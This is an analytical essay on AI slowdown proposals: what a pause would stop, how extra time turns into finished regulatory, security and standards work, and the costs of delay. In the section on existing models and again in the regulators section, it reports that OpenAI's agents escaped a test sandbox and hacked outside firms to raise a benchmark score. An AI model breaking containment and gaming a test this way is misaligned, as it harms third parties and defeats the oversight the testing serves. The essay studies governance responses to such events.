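# What a slowdown in AI development buys beyond alignment research

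## What a slowdown would stop and what it would leave running

A slowdown in AI development is any deliberate reduction in how fast developers produce more capable frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. In December 2026, they are the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A pause is a slowdown that temporarily stops a specified kind of development, usually training above some threshold. "Moratorium" is a broader term for a pause that a government, profession or company declares in any field of technology.

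People who call for a slowdown mostly want time for alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. They also want time for governments to build regulators, for laboratories to guard their models against theft, and for states to negotiate agreements and find ways to verify them. The public, employers, schools and courts could also catch up with existing AI. Whether a slowdown would help with any of this depends first on what it stops.

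### From training to use

Developers make a model in stages. In pretraining, a program runs an enormous amount of text, code and images through a network of numbers, repeatedly making small changes to the numbers until the network predicts the material well. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the trained model without having to repeat the training. Training compute is the total amount of calculation the training takes. Regulators like to use it as a measure because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model will be able to do until it exists.

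The next stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, or into an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a system scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The company then tests the model, and its staff usually use it before any customer does, sometimes for research on the next model.

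The company then releases the model, either by giving customers access over the internet while keeping the weights on its servers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. After that, every answer comes from running the same finished weights, which takes chips and electricity but no further training. The spread of existing AI systems through firms, public bodies and households is called diffusion, and it can continue for years after training ends.

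### Where the proposals bite

In an open letter of March 2023, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants something looser. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. According to The Indian Express, the limits he suggested that September could apply to training compute, the nature of training runs, or the use of AI inside a company to improve AI.

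Anthropic has since restricted itself in two ways. It moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making later models more capable. Small-scale research continues during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and safety and security work continues during the 14 days. Outsiders have to take the dates largely on trust. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic's own documents record the original start date. It accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

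Some Democrats in Congress want a moratorium on new data centres, which would limit the supply of computing for both training and everyday use. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described the idea in July as going mainstream in the party. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, making it a ban rather than a temporary slowdown.

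### What keeps running

If AI companies stopped training new models, every model already on sale would stay on sale, and firms that had not yet adopted AI would go on adopting it. Anthropic's own delay is a small example. As Tech Trenches notes, the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the same month it had planned to start pretraining their successor. In early December the head of the software firm Salesforce told analysts of "incredible acceleration in both adoption and consumption" of its AI products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a training pause would not stop customers from adopting those products.

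AI systems would also keep getting more capable during a pause. Unless the terms forbid it, developers can put existing models through more post-training, connect them to better tools and run more copies at once. If the pause covered training but not construction, developers would end it with more computing power than they had at the start. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects this year, the Los Angeles Times reports, and Amazon has just unveiled a faster chip.

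This has both a benefit and a drawback for the non-technical uses of time. The drawback is that the dangers posed by existing models would remain. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause starting the next day would have prevented more capable successors but left those agents just as able to hack into companies.

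In a slowdown, people would keep learning from the AI they have while the most capable models changed more slowly. A regulator drafting a testing rule, or a school rewriting its examinations, would be more likely to finish before the models it was responding to were out of date. This extra time to adapt is most of the case for a slowdown outside alignment research, but it only helps if regulators and schools use it.

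According to The Indian Express, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others who work on AI ethics complained that the signatories of the 2023 letter worried about hypothetical future threats and ignored the misuse of AI already under way.

### What advocates would do with the time

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for specific work to accompany a six-month pause. Laboratories and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. In parallel, developers would help policymakers establish dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, ways to mark AI-generated material, a system of auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions able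 to cope with economic and political disruption.

Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense back then" because the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time, and the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but it doesn't apply to most of the letter's list. Setting up a regulator or writing a liability rule doesn't require a deceptive model to study, although it is fair to reply that a regulator founded in 2023 would have had a less clear idea of what to regulate.

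The next letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out in July 2026, signed by more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories. They asked the US government to help build tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Some headlines described this as a call for a slowdown now, which is stronger than what they signed. The letter's text, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, has only one sentence on how the time would be used. It suggests that companies, governments and the wider public may all want a way to gain time to deal with emerging risks, develop better security and tighten oversight. Alignment research falls under emerging risks, but security and oversight are different kinds of work.

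Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, came closer that summer to naming adaptation as a purpose of a slowdown. According to Axios, he said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

Amodei's September essay is the fullest answer from a laboratory, though it mainly concerns laboratories themselves. He was alarmed by the Hugging Face attack and by early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human involvement. He argues that if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" and they used it to advance alignment, the risk of serious failure would fall greatly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the gains he expects: better-run operations, alignment, interpretability (finding out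 what happens inside a model) and longer testing. He adds that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that pacing would leave more time for "the necessary public deliberations".

His plan puts diplomacy on a separate timeline, starting with narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make room to negotiate limits later. So diplomacy also needs years, but the United States would have to pull further ahead of China during them, which is hard to do if frontier development stops.

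*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei's follow-up of 30 November, is more concrete and narrower. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and power for regulators to block models whose safeguards fall short of their capabilities. The speed limit would require every frontier developer to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, so that human researchers can study the new model. Anthropic's six-week delay is for protecting its weights and improving alignment. The five principles would give regulators a good deal to do, but none covers how workplaces, schools or the public would adjust.

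Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly short and wants development to stop. In his optimistic case, six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total twelve to eighteen months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The real gain would probably be smaller, since people could keep working on the successor during each wait.

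### December 2026

Anthropic says it is slowing a little. OpenAI has agreed to let in outside evaluators and has proposed a way to measure progress for pacing purposes, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*, but it also released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that America "must win the global AI competition". President Trump refused a slowdown in September, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 votes that most bills need in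 the Senate, and of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdiction.

### Would the work happen?

The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause and did not get it. In the roughly 44 months since, AI legislation in Congress has "largely stalled", as Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Time can therefore pass without the work getting done, though a pause might still have helped, since time is more useful to legislators when frontier models are not advancing. This autumn, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, began moving more than 100 others,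 and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities while still releasing new models, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Some of this work may have needed only a decision and a budget, not a pause. For each proposed use of a pause, it therefore matters whether anyone would do the work during the pause and whether they would have done it without one.

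## How extra time becomes finished work

Suppose a government wants a working AI regulator before the next large jump in capability. A pause helps only if it raises the odds that the regulator will be ready by then. For any job, the value of a pause is how much it raises the chance that people finish the job before more capable systems arrive.

Suppose that setting up the regulator takes between one and five years, with every finishing date in that range equally likely. Suppose also that more capable systems are two years away, or three with a one-year pause. The pause then raises the chance of finishing in time from 25% to 50%. The same pause doesn't help with a six-month job, which would be finished anyway, or a ten-year job, which would still be late. A pause can even lower the chance of finishing in time if officials relax because of it.

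Half-finished work is sometimes useful. A laboratory that has fixed half of its security holes is safer than one that has fixed none, but a treaty that only half the necessary countries have ratified may not bind any of them.

### What holds a job up

Some jobs are effort-limited, meaning their finishing date depends on how many people and how much money go into them. Anthropic's security repairs this autumn look like an example, since extra staff got them done without a pause in AI development. A pause gives a security team more months, but a bigger team might not need them. For effort-limited jobs, extra time is most valuable when the right people are too scarce to hire.

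Other jobs are calendar-limited, because they contain steps that money can hardly shorten. If a drug trial has to follow patients for two years, it takes two years however many doctors work on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom cites clinical trials in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) as one reason even very capable AI would be slow to reduce death rates. A calendar-limited job will finish during a pause only if all its remaining steps fit, so the job's starting date matters as much as the pause's length. A two-year trial that begins a year into a two-year pause will still be running when the pause ends.

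A job is exposure-limited if it advances only as people gain experience with the technology in use. For example, to learn which of an AI system's mistakes its doctors miss, a hospital needs many doctors to use the system on many patients. A pause in training keeps the system roughly the same, so what the hospital learned in spring still applies in autumn. If the pause also stopped people from using AI, this learning would end.

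Most jobs combine work that more people can speed up with work that they can't. A new regulator, for example, has to hire engineers, wait for a legislature to pass a statute, and learn from its first cases. If it is still waiting for the statute, hiring more engineers won't help it open sooner.

### When effort fades

The argument so far assumes that people work at the same rate throughout a pause. They may not, since attention and budgets tend to shift elsewhere once a problem feels less urgent. A small illustrative model gives a sense of how much this matters.

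If a team's effort starts at 1 team-year per year and halves every *h* years, then after *t* years the team has done (*h* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)) team-years of work. As *t* grows, this total approaches but never exceeds *h* / ln 2, or about 1.44*h*. The results below are for a job that needs 3 team-years.

| Effort halves every | Work ever done (team-years) | Time to finish the job |
|---|---|---|
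| 2 years | 2.9 | never |
| 2.5 years | 3.6 | 6.4 years |
| 3 years | 4.3 | 5.1 years |
| 5 years | 7.2 | 3.9 years |
| 10 years | 14.4 | 3.4 years |
| never | no limit | 3 years |

If *h* is below about 2.1 years, the team never finishes, even if the pause lasts forever.

Suppose that more capable systems are two years away, and that a three-year pause would make it five. A team that needs three years of steady effort to finish a job would be done before the systems arrive only if there is a pause. If the team's effort instead halves every three years, it finishes about six weeks too late even with the pause.

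In this model, each extra year of a pause adds less work than the year before. With *h* at three years, the team does 0.89 team-years of work in the first year and 0.11 in the tenth. Doubling the pause from three years to six raises the total only from about 2.2 team-years to 3.2. Hiring early helps much more. A team that starts 50% larger, with effort declining at the same rate, finishes in 2.7 years instead of 5.1. Even if effort halves every two years, the larger team finishes in about 3.4 years, while the original team never finishes.

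Real effort doesn't fade this smoothly, and it can recover after a new scare. Without a pause, each new AI model might cause such a scare, so a pause could itself make effort fade faster. This model of fading effort is also of little use for calendar-limited work, where a small staff may be enough as long as someone is there to take each step when it is due.

### How long readiness takes

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that there was a more than one in ten chance that AI capable of transforming the world would arrive within a few years. He thought it unrealistic to have adequate protection in place by then. Security against theft could take years to build, and nobody could predict when the necessary alignment breakthroughs would come, so even decades might not be enough.

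If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a global pause on more capable general-purpose AI, on the chips for large training runs, and on the algorithms that would make up for a lack of chips. He was much less sure about the partial pauses that governments might adopt. He guessed that a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably do good even if enforcement was weak at first, because it would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. He expected harm from a patchily enforced executive order that the next administration would probably overturn.

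Karnofsky's long list of unfinished work is a good reason to want more time, but it doesn't show that a short pause would be worth much, because an extra year hardly changes the chance of finishing work that may take decades.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a partial account of how extra time becomes finished work in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He expects the easiest safety gains to come early in a slowdown, so even a few years could make a significant difference. He argues that if humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, then anyone who rules out slowing down is planning to die in those scenarios. He focuses mainly on alignment, but also mentions using the time to prepare for advanced AI more generally, strengthen the system that enforces the slowdown, and improve how societies make decisions.

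He warns that a slowdown may not help with every other risk as much as it helps with alignment. More time might let countries absorb AI while preserving their checks and balances. But an international body strong enough to halt AI development could become a dangerous concentration of power, which might make those checks and balances harder to preserve.

Carlsmith is also doubtful about very long pauses. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. These efficiency gains would probably slow if fewer people could run large experiments, though AI systems that do research might speed them up again. He concludes that a large coalition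 could sustain a pause for at least a few years, but that sustaining one for decades would be very hard.

This rules out some uses of the time. A few writers want to use a pause to raise human intelligence biologically, so that smarter people can work on alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because researchers have to do the biology first, and the enhanced people have to exist before they can start work.

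### Pausing early or late

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) reviews a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. The organisers couldn't find anybody to defend a plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter that asked for one. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway. After the pause, everyone would be roughly where they started, except that chips would have improved and rivals who ignored the pause would have caught up.

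Alexander accepted that people could use the six months to prepare "socially/politically", but he thought a plain pause would use the time poorly because such preparation depends on a plan. He described two better versions. In a "surgical" pause, developers wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for about as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows. In a "regulatory" pause, which the debate participant David Manheim favoured, development stops until governments have set up an agency to monitor frontier models. Unlike a fixed six-month pause, the regulatory version ends only when a specific job is finished.

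Holly Elmore, who was leading protests against AI companies, replied that Alexander had relied too much on opponents of a pause for this distinction. She said campaigners mostly wanted a long pause so that governments could put effective regulation in place. She was probably right about the campaigners. The 2023 letter also listed work to be done, but six months is very little time to set up a regulator.

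Bostrom takes the case for pausing late much further. He wants developers to move quickly to AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He argues that this would bring a "safety windfall", because once the system exists, researchers can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderately for several years, and hardly at all after that.

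This picture is plausible for alignment research but not for most other jobs. A legislature doesn't suddenly get more done in the first month after AGI arrives, and a treaty needs as many ratifications as before. If governments waited until then to start work that is limited by calendar time, a pause of a few months would end long before they had finished. A late pause helps them only if they begin years earlier and use it for the last steps.

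Governments that wait may also lose the ability to impose a pause. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from a workshop on AI governance research, this could happen if the necessary hardware spreads, algorithms keep improving, or somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. These possibilities give governments a reason to prepare early even if they intend to pause late.

In 2023, Karnofsky proposed a compromise in which people would agree in advance on conditions for a pause. Those who disagreed about the size of the danger could still agree that development should stop after certain findings, such as a model having a specific dangerous ability, until protections were ready. He hoped companies would begin by writing such conditions into their responsible scaling policies, which are published rules on the safeguards they need before going further.

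That hope has not worked out well at Anthropic, where Karnofsky later led the rewriting of the company's policy. In his post on *responsible scaling policy v3*, he wrote that he expected some people to be upset that the new version moved away from "hard commitments". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the company's reasons. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A conditional pause therefore works poorly if the company that would have to stop also decides whether the condition has been met.

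### What happens when the pause ends

The AI researcher Nora Belrose thought a pause would probably backfire. According to *Pause For Thought*, she argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that theorising before such models existed had led the field into dead ends that still confuse it. She also expected that safety research would slow because it would need government approval, and that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. She expected the question of when to lift the pause to become a culture war with little connection to the state of the research.

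Her argument about experiments mainly concerns alignment, but her other arguments apply to nearly every use of the extra time. A regulator that has to spend the pause defending it gets less done, and officials can't plan a three-year project if an election might end the pause after one year.

Belrose and Alexander both discuss overhang, the unused potential that builds up when training is paused but chips and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, companies could use it all at once. A school or court would then face one large change instead of several small ones, and the preparations it had just completed might not suit that change.

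According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to faster progress later only if governments suddenly lift it or developers evade it, and if progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been without the limit. Governments could avoid much of the jump by lifting the limit gradually. Belrose doubted that they would do this, because progress in countries outside the pause would create pressure to lift it quickly. Her worry applies most to a pause that only a few countries join.

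Bostrom worries that a pause could hinder work that depends on exposure to AI systems. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause and explosive progress follows, the world will have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to living with them.

Part of the reply to Bostrom's objection is that people would still have today's systems. Tom Reed summarises an interview in which the guest describes a large "product overhang", meaning that existing models are so far from full adoption that society could spend years learning to use them better even if training stopped. This is a good answer for a business that has barely begun to use AI, but it doesn't give anyone experience with the models that would have been released during the pause. If the pause ended in a large jump, people would be expert only in outdated AI. If developers released the later models in steps,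 most of Bostrom's objection would no longer apply.

### The price of waiting

In his main argument, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives them more expected years of life even at a 97% risk that it kills everyone.

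Delay is a separate choice. In his models, another year of delay is worthwhile roughly when it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than a person's chance of dying during that year. He usually finds that a modest delay is best, though the right length depends heavily on how fast safety improves. He stresses that his analysis counts only the interests of people alive today and doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

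Carlsmith accepts the structure of Bostrom's argument but thinks it overstates the harm of delay. Bostrom sets the yearly chance of death at 2.5%, which is what an average of 40 remaining years implies if the risk is constant. Carlsmith uses 0.75%, from about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. The lower figure looks right for a delay of a few years, since it counts the people who would die in those years, and it fits Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Carlsmith also thinks ignoring future people is a glaring omission. For humanity as a whole, he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. On his figures, the reduction in AI risk needed to justify another year of delay is somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

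The same figures can be applied to work other than alignment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a two-year pause raises the chance of finishing a treaty in time by 25 percentage points. On Carlsmith's figure for individual deaths, the pause must cut the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 points to be worthwhile, so the finished treaty would have to cut that risk by about 6 points to justify the pause on its own. On his figure for humanity as a whole, the treaty would have to cut it by only 0.8 points. But the treaty needn't justify the pause on its own, because regulators, security engineers and schools would all use the same two years without adding to the delay.

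## Building regulators able to oversee frontier AI

A regulator for frontier AI has to find out what a new model can do, decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and stop the developer if they aren't. To make that possible, a government has to pass a law, fund an agency, hire technical staff, obtain models and the computing power to test them, develop the tests, write detailed rules, check that companies follow them, and punish those that don't. Many of these steps can overlap, but one late step can make the others useless. Britain, for example, has more than 100 technical staff testing models but no legal right to see any of them. The European Union has strong legal powers, with about 40 people to apply them to frontier models.

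### Legal authority

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models, until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

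The EU AI Act therefore took more than five years to go from first draft to usable powers, and extra officials could not have shortened that by much. The law also left a gap for testing. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face escaped during pre-release testing, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports a New York Times finding that the attack fell into a murky area because the Act generally exempts such testing.

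Britain has no such law. In November a committee of MPs asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the MPs found ten gaps, including no statutory power to access models or halt unsafe development, and no mandatory incident reporting. They want a new regulator that could pause risky training and block releases.

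In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking her FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. That would be a loss, since Democrats will need Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate.

Political agreement limits how quickly governments can build regulators, and a pause doesn't create that agreement. Legislators could get around this by creating the regulator and the pause in the same law, as a bill in Congress would do by tying a pause to a new federal department.

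### Money and staff

A government can build a testing body quickly once it decides to fund one. Britain put together its first team in four months and launched it as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious security risks rather than bias or free speech, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from DSIT, the science department that runs the institute. DSIT reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models.

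The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also dates from November 2023. It gets about $10 million a year, against about £66 million for the British institute, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Its funding is roughly a ninth as much, and time can't explain the gap because both bodies have had the same amount of it. In October the British government promised its institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which would cover nearly two years at the current rate of spending.

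Brussels has found hiring harder. The Commission's AI Office has about 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 for the unit that evaluates frontier models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described 38 additional people joining the AI Office that same week, but these were probably the existing unit, since the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit in late September.

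The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that rigid EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. The policy group Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

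If the safety unit had no staff when the Act entered into force, it has grown by about 18 people a year. At that rate it would need between six and seven more years to reach 160. A one-year pause would let it add about 18 people before the next generation of models arrived, so better salaries would probably help more.

Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who worked on its AI ethics recommendation, is more hopeful. She thinks building public oversight is a more urgent use of a pause than anything Amodei proposed in September, and that a slowdown called by government could help develop the talent for it. That might happen if some researchers left the laboratories for public service while there was less frontier work to do. But companies that expected the pause to end would have good reason to keep paying them.

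### Models, computing power and tests

The British institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The arrangement worked well in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and its findings came out six days after the announcement, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

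By September the arrangement looked less secure. The institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was done. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that on 12 October Britain's AI minister said the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. But after three years of hiring and training, the institute still depended on the goodwill of foreign companies and their government. More time wouldn't change that, though a legal right of access to any model sold in Britain might.

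Testing also costs more than it used to. In July the institute warned that cheap tests may understate what a model can do in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model often succeeds at a hard task only after using a great deal of computing power. A regulator with a small computing budget could therefore pass a model that a rich attacker could use to do much more than its tests showed. During a pause, the regulator could spend the same budget testing a few models in depth instead of starting again with every release.

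Testers can find a fault in a model much faster than they can show that it has none. The institute's attack team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, but a similar amount of testing would not have shown that the chatbot was safe.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led a study of how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Most scored fairly well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential work by security agencies. But the pattern makes sense, because a minister can create an institution quickly, while researchers need years to develop evaluation methods.

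### The EU gives itself more time

The EU's experience with what the AI Act calls high-risk systems is the closest thing to a real-world test of whether regulators use extra time. Most of these systems are not frontier models. They are either AI used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, or AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Companies were supposed to meet the rules for sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 and for regulated products from 2 August 2027.

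The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it complies with the matching part of the law unless they have evidence that it doesn't. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and the procedure for assessing conformity. More than a year after that deadline, the Commission had not approved any of these standards.

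The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for providing examples to help companies work out whether their systems were high-risk, according to Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026). Several member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, the new dates depended on whether the standards were ready, but legislators fixed them at 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the preamble attributes the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.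 Those problems were real, but politics was also a problem, and the New York Times investigation that Uuk summarises found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the whole Act.

The extra time comes to 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. Four months in, the results are modest.

| Unfinished work | Original deadline | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard on quality management | April 2025 | Approved on 14 October 2026 |
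| Standards on the other nine subjects | April 2025 | No approvals reported |
| Guidance on which systems are high-risk | February 2026 | Still a draft in November |
| National authorities | August 2025 | Germany has now appointed its main one |

The finished standard, EN 18286, sets out how a company should manage quality, including how it monitors a product after sale. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard under the Act, and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) gives the date. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that Germany chose its Federal Network Agency as the central authority, with the financial regulator handling banks and insurers.

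The postponement did little to produce the standard, which came out 11 weeks after the new dates took effect. Standards bodies need far longer than that to draft and agree on a text, so most of the work must have been done already. But the extra time has already been of some use, even if nobody worked harder because of it. Under the old dates, the standard would have come out ten weeks after the rules began to apply, whereas companies now have more than a year to put it into practice.

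Whether it was enough depends on the standards for the other nine subjects. If those arrive in autumn 2027, companies will have only weeks to apply them. The fixed dates put pressure on everyone to avoid this, whereas the Commission's original proposal would have let slow drafting push back the deadline.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems while development continues. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be covered only if their makers later change the design significantly, with separate treatment for systems meant for public authorities. Each extra month of delay therefore lets more systems onto the market that may never have to comply. A pause in AI development would instead slow the arrival of new models while officials caught up.

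### Audits and enforcement

Some American states plan to rely on private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California is setting up a registry of AI auditors. Both depend on enough qualified people being available. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of these people, and California's registry may be the first serious attempt at one, if the state can decide what counts as qualified. Britain's public testing body has just over 100 technical staff and the one in Brussels has about 40 safety staff, which gives some idea of how scarce these people are. Audit firms will compete with regulators and laboratories to hire them.

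A slowdown would give audit firms more time to train people and reduce the number of new models that need auditing. The second effect is immediate and doesn't depend on anyone using the time well.

An audit is of limited use if the auditor can't stop anything. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, give warnings or publish their concerns, but can't halt a release. It proposes that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one, so that everyone can see if checking is falling behind. A laboratory could do this now, without a pause or a new law. The paper also examines fifty older safeguards, including football referees and stock-exchange trading halts, and concludes that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

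The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. That same month the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings in outside views, adopted its rules of procedure and elected its co-chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Act had entered into force more than two years earlier.

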